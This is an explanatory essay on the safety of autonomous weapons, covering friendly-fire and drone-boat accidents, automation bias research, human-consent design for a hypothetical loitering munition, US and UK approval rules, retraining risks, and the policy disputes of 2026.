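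U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. The summary omits the IFF and Link 16 failures, which makes the accident look more like a purely human error than it was. The full investigation covers them but also calls the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy relieved him of command the following month.

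Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected other ships too. They said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting the ships' Aegis combat system and had started 15 training initiatives. Both kinds of fix are necessary. A better-trained crew might have questioned the picture, but a person who relies on faulty equipment can easily repeat its error, just as a runtime monitor can when it shares a sensor with the main software.

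### Drone boats off California

In 2025 the US Navy had three accidents or breakdowns while testing drone boats. None of the boats is known to have carried live weapons. In May, during an attempt to launch 30 boats running Anduril's software, boats rejected their inputs and idled. Crews were still towing them to shore at 9 the next morning, according to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Stopping was presumably meant to be the safe response, but the drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels.

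The second accident occurred in Channel Islands Harbor on 23 June, at about 3:28 in the afternoon, according to a Navy statement to DefenseScoop. Support boats were towing drone boats out to sea, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. One drone suddenly switched to autonomous mode. Katrina Manson tells what happened next in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced by Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026):

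1. The software required the drone to stay 80 metres away from every other object, so it sped off, still tied to the towboat.
2. It swung from side to side across the towboat's path and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water.
3. It turned and came back towards the towboat at speed, for reasons that remain unclear.
4. Another captain steered between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled him out.

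All this took three minutes, far longer than the 20 seconds in the time budget. But the towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone, so the extra time didn't help him. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a command that released the lock on autonomous mode. Engineers added a physical button to block such commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. These are good fixes for this fault, but someone on the towboat would still need a way to stop the drone.

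In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone rammed it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters reporting in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents involved both software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

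Anduril has objected to coverage of its failed tests, telling Defence Industry Europe that reporters concentrate on a few incidents among thousands of tests a year (*Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). News stories are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, and tests are meant to find faults. But Anduril's objection doesn't establish whether people could regain control once a test went wrong.

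### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. People may fail to notice a problem because the machine gave no warning, or they may follow advice that other evidence contradicts. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both errors in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to flag certain events, the students using it caught 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

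Colin Holbrook and colleagues tried a more military task in 2024. Participants saw pictures of eight targets, each for less than a second and each with a symbol for friend or enemy. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and decided whether to fire a drone's missile at it. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and the participants could change their minds. In the larger of two experiments, they did so about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The participants were not soldiers and had little but memory to rely on, so trained operators with a live picture would probably do better.

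Experience with AI seems to affect how readily people trust it, but trust doesn't rise steadily with experience. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more.

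Long watches make errors harder to catch. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. A Patriot crew looking for one misclassified aircraft among thousands has a much harder version of this problem.

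Other duties also draw operators' attention away from monitoring. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. People caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures. UNIDIR, citing aerospace research, adds that automation can increase operators' mental workload while reducing their awareness of what the system is doing.

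Even a person who gets a clear request to take over may be slow. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in 2017. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, but the slowest takeover took about 26 seconds. The drivers faced no emergency, so some may have taken their time. If an operator's reaction times varied as widely, the faulty Lapwings would begin 2 dives in the typical case and 7 in the worst. Designers should therefore plan for slow reactions instead of average ones.

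### Giving the operator a better chance

Operators need to see what the weapon is about to do and why. A Patriot screen could have warned the tactical director that any launcher made ready would fire immediately. Operators also need to see which information is missing or old. On Gettysburg, the message "IFF has received no valid reply from any aircraft for 40 minutes" would have been more useful than an "unknown" tag, which could mean either a strange aircraft or broken equipment.

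In a 2016 experiment, Joseph Mercado, Jessie Chen and colleagues had people choose between plans that software proposed for a group of uncrewed vehicles. They made better choices, and took no longer to decide, when the display also showed the software's reasoning and uncertainty. But this was a planning task, and an operator with 12 seconds to stop a weapon's dive has time for only a picture and a few words.

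The most effective change is to require consent before the weapon fires, so that a distracted or overloaded operator causes a missed target instead of a wrong strike. Suppose one operator supervises ten Lapwings, each Lapwing requests approval every 2 minutes on average, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. The operator would receive 200 seconds of work every 2 minutes, so at least 40% of the requests would go unanswered. The Lapwing's specification requires the munition to return to searching if it receives no answer within 30 seconds. If silence counted as approval, at least 40% of the attacks would go ahead without anyone having judged them.

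Giving each operator three munitions would cut the work to 60 seconds in every 120. Some questions would still arrive while the operator was answering another, but few would expire. The army would need four operators for ten Lapwings instead of one, and would be tempted to save the expense. Limiting how fast the weapons can attack would be cheaper. If the group could begin only one dive every 20 seconds, the operator in the time budget would stop all but the first of the faulty munitions.

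Operators need practice with failures to judge well when to consent. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues taught 24 people to run a simulated control system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail in training checked its advice more often afterwards, though the training didn't completely prevent overreliance. Hawley likewise recommends difficult cases over rote drills, and says that Patriot operators need to stay in their jobs long enough to become experts. The Army often moves them on too soon. For the Lapwing, instructors could add tractors labelled "radar truck" to ordinary simulator sessions without warning, and record how many the operators approve.

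The operator should also have some evidence that the targeting software didn't produce. If the Lapwing's screen shows only a box labelled "radar truck", the operator can do little except agree. With the original picture, the radio signal and a recent report from scouts, a careful operator can check the label and disagree if it seems wrong. Designers can look for places where the operator would lack such evidence during the hazard analysis, before they build the screen.

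### When the operator makes things worse

People can also misread correct information. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the human operator's role in this case and the later shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine and Iran.

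Operators can also be too slow or too cautious. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. He supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which an enemy sends more missiles at once than people can handle. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's 2003 missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

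Whether an operator helps therefore depends on how many friendly flights and missiles are in the sky. The flight and missile counts in the table's first column come from the 2003 war, and all the other numbers are invented. The automatic system mistakes 1 friendly flight in 20,000 for a threat. An operator who must approve every shot prevents half of these mistakes, but is too slow for 5% of the real missiles.

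| | Iraq, 2003 | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 400 |
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 200 |
| Friendly aircraft lost in automatic mode | 2 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft the operator saves | 1 | 0.01 |
| Extra missiles that get through | 0.45 | 10 |

In the first case, the operator saves about one aircraft but lets roughly half a missile through. In the second, the operator saves almost nobody and lets ten more missiles through. The same crew may face both conditions in one day, and the Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve attacks by aircraft and missiles at the same time.

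Letting the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles and requiring consent for everything else would have worked badly in 2003. The software labelled the F/A-18's track as a ballistic missile, so the system would still have fired without consent. It labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew, who believed that label, would probably have consented. A second radar at another site could confirm that a track is real before an automatic launch, if it is in range and the data link between the two radars works.

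## Approving the weapon and rechecking it after changes

By the time someone has to approve the Lapwing, the army has test scores, proofs, a table of safe states and records of how crews behaved, but none of these is enough on its own to show that the weapon is fit to use. An assurance case connects them in a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

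Britain's Ministry of Defence requires safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, for its military equipment, but they can be done badly. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that careful work would have exposed the fire risk. Its compilers had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

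### A short case for the Lapwing

The top-level claim in the Lapwing's case is that the weapon causes at most one unintended engagement per 1,000 missions when used over open farmland against one model of radar truck. It has to include the use as well as the weapon. Six steps support the claim.

| Step | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the important hazards | Analysis of parts and of control, reviewed by crews | A hazard nobody thought of |
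| The warhead is live only inside the box and before time runs out | Proofs about the transition table and warhead code, a separate monitor, measured delays | False satellite signals that also fool the monitor |
| The camera mistakes at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for the truck | Tests on secret pictures, then flights | Vehicles, light or angles unlike those in the tests |
| **Weakest:** a stray matching signal occurs near at most 1 in 40 of those vehicles | A survey of radio signals over farmland | An enemy who moves some transmitters |
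| Faults lead to a safe state | Engineers break parts on purpose, on the ground and in flight | Faults that nothing on board detects |
| Crews launch only inside the operating envelope | Exercises and launch records | Haste, or old intelligence |

The step about stray signals is the weakest because the case relies heavily on it and the enemy can make it false overnight. If every vehicle had a matching signal nearby, the receiver would filter out nothing. With 20 vehicles per mission and 1 mistake per 1,000 vehicles, the weapon would then make a wrong strike every 50 missions on average.

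The army could make its approval depend on a fresh survey. If a scout drone passes 119 vehicles in the district and picks up no matching signal near any of them, that supports the 1 in 40 figure with 95% confidence. The result holds only while the transmitters stay where they are, so the approval should have an expiry date even if the weapon doesn't change.

Doubts also add up across the six steps. If the engineers are 95% sure of each step and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. It could be as high as 95% if the steps can only fail together, or as low as 70% if no two can fail together. An official who checks the steps one at a time may not notice this.

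The people who write an assurance case usually want the weapon to pass, as the Nimrod's engineers wanted their aircraft to. A sensible army therefore gives the case to a separate team whose job is to find flaws in it, and records both the objections the team could substantiate and those it could not.

### Two reviews for an American weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires two senior reviews for most new autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. Fielding here means any operational use, even of prototypes. Three officials must all approve the weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

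| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the real controls and training |
| Time and area | The design ends engagements within the intended limits, or asks | No separate entry |
| Bystanders | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to them | No separate entry |
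| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, and somebody watches for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Corrections | No separate entry | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
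| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Both reviews also cover the department's ethical principles for AI. None of the criteria contains a number. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but sets none itself. Two groups of officials could reach opposite decisions about the Lapwing's 1 in 1,000 without breaking the rules.

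Four groups of weapons skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations against such equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

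The Lapwing fits none of these exemptions, so it would need both reviews. A ship's defensive gun would normally be exempt, and so would a Patriot guarding a base in automatic mode. The exemption exists because defensive weapons leave little time to get a person's approval. The Patriot's 2003 record is a reason not to treat the exemption as a sign that these weapons are safe. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

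The officials who conduct the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them when there is an urgent military need. The waiver covers only those reviews, so the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still apply, although a weapon that an army needs next month will have had little testing or legal review.

Outsiders can't tell how often officials have approved, refused or waived anything. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary. But the directive allows such weapons if they are approved, and the approval could be secret.

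The reviews may also miss the software that commands the weapons. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone, although battle-management programs will soon choose targets and assign drones to them. If such a program sent a simple homing drone at a truck, an official who looked only at the drone might classify it as an exempt semi-autonomous weapon, even though no person had picked the truck. Bondar and Mande would extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets once activated. That seems right, since the directive's test is whether an operator selected the target.

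### Whether the directive has changed

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 required an updated directive by 3 September. There was no public sign of one by early December, but the Pentagon could have issued it without announcing it. The 2023 directive is therefore still the best public guide to the American rules, though it may be incomplete because the order also called for a classified annex.

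The order itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives some idea of the direction. It requires a yearly review of the directive and directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms, but it does not define predictability. Robustness includes keeping up performance outside the intended operating conditions, so a Lapwing that kept finding trucks in fog would count as robust even if its crew could not predict what else it might attack there.

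Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator worried about the timetable, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. A yearly review is a good idea for rules about a technology that changes this fast, but whether this one helps depends on what the Pentagon removes. The pressure to field weapons is also growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the military plans to have a new command for drones and other uncrewed weapons working by October 2027.

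### Legal reviews and Britain's rules

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol. The United States has not, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

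Lawyers reviewing the Lapwing need to know what its software will select, whereas for a new rifle they can mostly ask what the bullet does to a body. The legal review therefore depends on the same test results as the engineers' case. Lawyers can approve the weapon only for the uses they have evidence about. For example, a review completed before the tests in haze can't establish that the Lapwing distinguishes trucks from buses in those conditions. Their approval covers a type of weapon, so the commander still has to judge each attack.

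Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, version 1.1 dates from November 2024 and its standard is "appropriate human oversight". The policy covers AI throughout defence, and the Ministry of Defence has appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers to put it into practice. The ministry's summary of their 2025 report describes the work as the start of a journey (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025).

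The British approach has an advantage for the software that Bondar and Mande worry about, because the policy applies to a program even if it doesn't count as a weapon. An army could reasonably want both this wider coverage and the American requirement that three named officials decide about each autonomous weapon that isn't exempt.

### When an update reopens the tests

Approval applies to one version of a weapon in one set of conditions. Under the directive, engineers must check and test any change made after the initial operational tests to ensure it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. They must also look for new operating states. The Pentagon's operational test office can order extra tests for each new or revised state, and a change to the transition table may require repeating the operational tests on the whole weapon.

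A weapon needs a new pair of senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The rules might apply to the Lapwing as follows.

| Change | What it probably reopens |
|---|---|
| The operator gets 60 seconds to answer instead of 30 | Tests of the Asking state |
| The munition can land in a field and wait for a truck | Tests of a new state, and perhaps all the operational tests |
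| Engineers retrain the camera's network | All recognition tests and some flights, plus senior review if the change is substantial |
| The Lapwing may attack a second model of truck | Recognition tests, legal review and probably both senior reviews |
| The enemy puts transmitters beside tractors | More tests, even though nobody has touched the weapon |

The seemingly small feature of landing to wait gives the Lapwing seven states instead of six, which raises the number of possible moves between states from 30 to 42. The designers have to permit or exclude each of the 12 new moves. They also have to decide whether the 20-minute clock runs while the munition sits in the field, and what happens if a child picks it up.

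Retraining, by contrast, adds no state and changes no row of the transition table, so the directive's most specific rules don't apply. Yet it can change what the weapon attacks more than any other update can. Testers have to rely on the general rule about changes and on someone's judgement of what is "substantial".

### Why a retrained network can get worse

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add 1 to other numbers, then taught it to add 2. As it learned the new sums, it quickly stopped getting the old ones right. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because a network stores everything it learns in the same adjustable numbers, so training that improves one answer can make another worse.

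An invented recogniser with two adjustable numbers, or weights, shows how. It multiplies the strength of each feature in a picture by that feature's weight, adds the results, and reports a truck if the total is above 0.7. The weight starts at 0 for a large boxy shape and at 1 for a visible antenna. In snow, only a fifth of the antenna shows, so the recogniser misses the truck. The developers retrain it on pictures of snowy trucks alone until the total for those pictures is 1. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature appears, which brings the weights to 0.77 for the shape and 1.15 for the antenna.

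| Picture | Boxy shape | Antenna | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in clear weather | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| Truck in snow | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Bus | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

The update did what the developers wanted, but the recogniser now also reports buses as trucks, because nothing in the new training pictures discouraged it from relying on the boxy shape. If the developers had mixed the old bus pictures back in, training could have found better weights, such as 0 and 5, which put both trucks above 0.7 and leave the bus at 0. Keeping old pictures in the training set is the usual remedy, but it protects only the abilities those pictures exercise.

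An average score can hide this kind of damage. Suppose the old and new networks each label 9,700 out of 10,000 pictures correctly. The new network may have corrected 200 of the old mistakes and made 200 new ones, all on ambulances. Testers should compare the two versions picture by picture and treat any new mistake on a protected vehicle as a reason to stop.

### Updating in the middle of a war

The directive requires engineers to show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, but it also requires them to test their changes, and these requirements are in tension.

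Suppose the enemy's new transmitters make the Lapwing attack the wrong target on 1 mission in 200, and the engineers produce a retrained version in three days. To show with 95% confidence that the new version fails less often than that, they would need 598 test flights without a failure, which would take about 37 days at 16 flights a day. At 20 missions a day, the army would fly 740 missions in that time.

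- If it keeps using the old version, it should expect about four wrong strikes.
- If it switches to the new version at once, it might have none, or many more than four.
- If it grounds the Lapwing, it causes no wrong strikes, but the radar trucks survive.
- If it keeps the old version and uses it only where there are 2 civilian vehicles in the box instead of 20, it should expect about 0.4 wrong strikes.

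The last choice is often the best one available. It changes where the army uses the weapon instead of how the weapon behaves, so nobody has to trust new software.

Designers can also reduce retesting by separating the parts that change often from those that keep the weapon within its limits. The proof about the Lapwing's transition table holds for any camera output, so engineers who replace the camera's network would have to repeat the recognition tests but not the proof. They can then release the new version to a few munitions, check what they hit, and go back to the old version if anything looks wrong.

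Ukraine and Russia show why armies feel this pressure. According to Bondar and Mande, volunteers began Ukraine's Delta battle-management system as a digital map in 2016, and it gained applications as soldiers needed new functions. They argue that Russia learns from every engagement of its autonomous drones, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". That is a strong argument for starting trials early but a weaker one for skipping them, because an army learns from an engagement only if it can find out what the weapon hit.

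AI tools can now write updates faster than people can check them. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function, and programmes must record which models, versions and important data sets they used. Those records would help investigators trace a fault, but reviewers will catch fewer faults before approval if they have little time to check the code.

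### Whether there are enough people to check

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a survey of 10 officials who were building 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the 10 identify targets, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
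- Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

These principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The answer about monitoring is still worrying, because most of the Pentagon's AI projects never face the review that requires an autonomous weapon to have a monitoring plan before fielding.

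In 2023, the office that teaches programmes about the principles had permission to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify who oversees AI, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

The operational test office, which decides what the Lapwing's updates would reopen, is shrinking too. In 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress sets the final budget, so the cut may be smaller.

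In a January speech that NPR quotes, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) did find that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, but GAO proposes requiring mature technologies, which takes early testing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a December 2025 article, lists four practices that GAO found the department's test policies did not fully reflect: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital models of the weapon, and collecting users' opinions along the way. All four can save time by exposing faults before they are expensive to fix.

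### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may turn some of the directive's rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the version of the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would make the senior reviews a legal requirement. It would also require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, to have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

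A statute would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive but not a law. The repository may be the most useful part. Near misses are far more common than wrong strikes, so testers could learn from them sooner, and each service could learn of faults that the others discover.

The fail-safe clause is harder to apply. Manual control is a sensible fallback for a gun with a crew beside it, but a Lapwing that has lost its radio link can't hand control to anyone, which is why it has safe states. Read strictly, the clause could rule out any weapon that keeps attacking when its operator can't reach it.

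These provisions are not yet settled. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text and the House published a version, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. Negotiators often change or drop committee language, so a weapons programme should check the enacted law before designing to the June wording.

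### How much predictability is enough

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban those that target people, and would limit the rest to military objects, to places without civilians, and to short missions in small areas that a person can supervise and stop. The best argument for this position is that attackers have a legal duty to weigh expected harm, which they cannot do without predicting the weapon's effects. Unlike a court ruling, a ban would also apply before the first disaster.

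The Lapwing meets some of these conditions, since it attacks a military object and operates for 20 minutes in a small area. But it encounters about 20 civilian vehicles per mission, and jamming can prevent its operators from recalling it, so the Red Cross's rules would probably exclude it from ordinary farmland. They might allow it over an evacuated front line with a working link.

The United States and some other governments prefer to judge weapons case by case. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that their standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting. This approach reflects more accurately how predictability works, and any fixed rule would be wrong for some weapons. Its weakness is that the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon and publish nothing, and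 their superior can waive the process.

Others would compare the machine with the people it replaces. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, since they don't have to shoot first to save themselves and don't act out of fear or revenge. Suppose crews who steer drones by video hit the wrong thing on 1 mission in 200, and the Lapwing on 1 in 1,000. Rejecting the Lapwing because it is imperfect would then cause four more wrong strikes in every 1,000 missions.

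That argument would be strong if the figures were sound and the number of missions stayed the same, but neither is likely. Armies seldom measure human errors on comparable missions. And a weapon that needs no pilot is easier to use, so the army might fly 10,000 missions instead of 1,000, and wrong strikes would rise from 5 to 10. The comparison also leaves out the chance that one fault makes every Lapwing fail on the same day.

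### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who gets to judge the evidence. In January, the Pentagon moved to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association describes as "unprecedented coercive actions", including declaring the company a risk to the military supply chain.

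Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in a public statement that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's most capable general-purpose models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's test manual lends this some support, since it leaves out generative AI for now. The argument doesn't apply to every machine-learning system, because a narrow recogniser like the Lapwing's is much easier to test than a model that can answer questions about anything.

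Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for weapons without human involvement, and that a company should not dictate military decisions. Their best point is about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. A supplier also doesn't see the classified tests or know the mission. Trump's June memorandum made their position policy by requiring that no company be able to block or disable an AI system that troops depend on.

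Both sides can be partly right. A government is entitled to decide which lawful weapons it fields, and a manufacturer that knows its product's limits may refuse to sell it for uses beyond them. The dispute would have mattered less if the government's reviews had been open enough for outsiders to see that someone had checked the weapon.

### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed a common rule for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They still use different phrases for the human role. The Cove lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, and "meaningful human control" for 42 states that made a joint statement in September 2025. An engineer can't determine from any of these phrases how predictable a weapon has to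 be.

The talks came closest to the engineer's problem in 2023, when the group of government experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are the main entries in the Lapwing's operating envelope, and a state can adopt them without settling what "meaningful" or "appropriate" means.

The UN's leadership had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security wrote in July of that year that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because states still disagreed about definitions. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and its mandate gave it until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to finish. Any treaty will bind only the states that join it, and each of them will still have to decide whether the evidence for a particular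 weapon is good enough.
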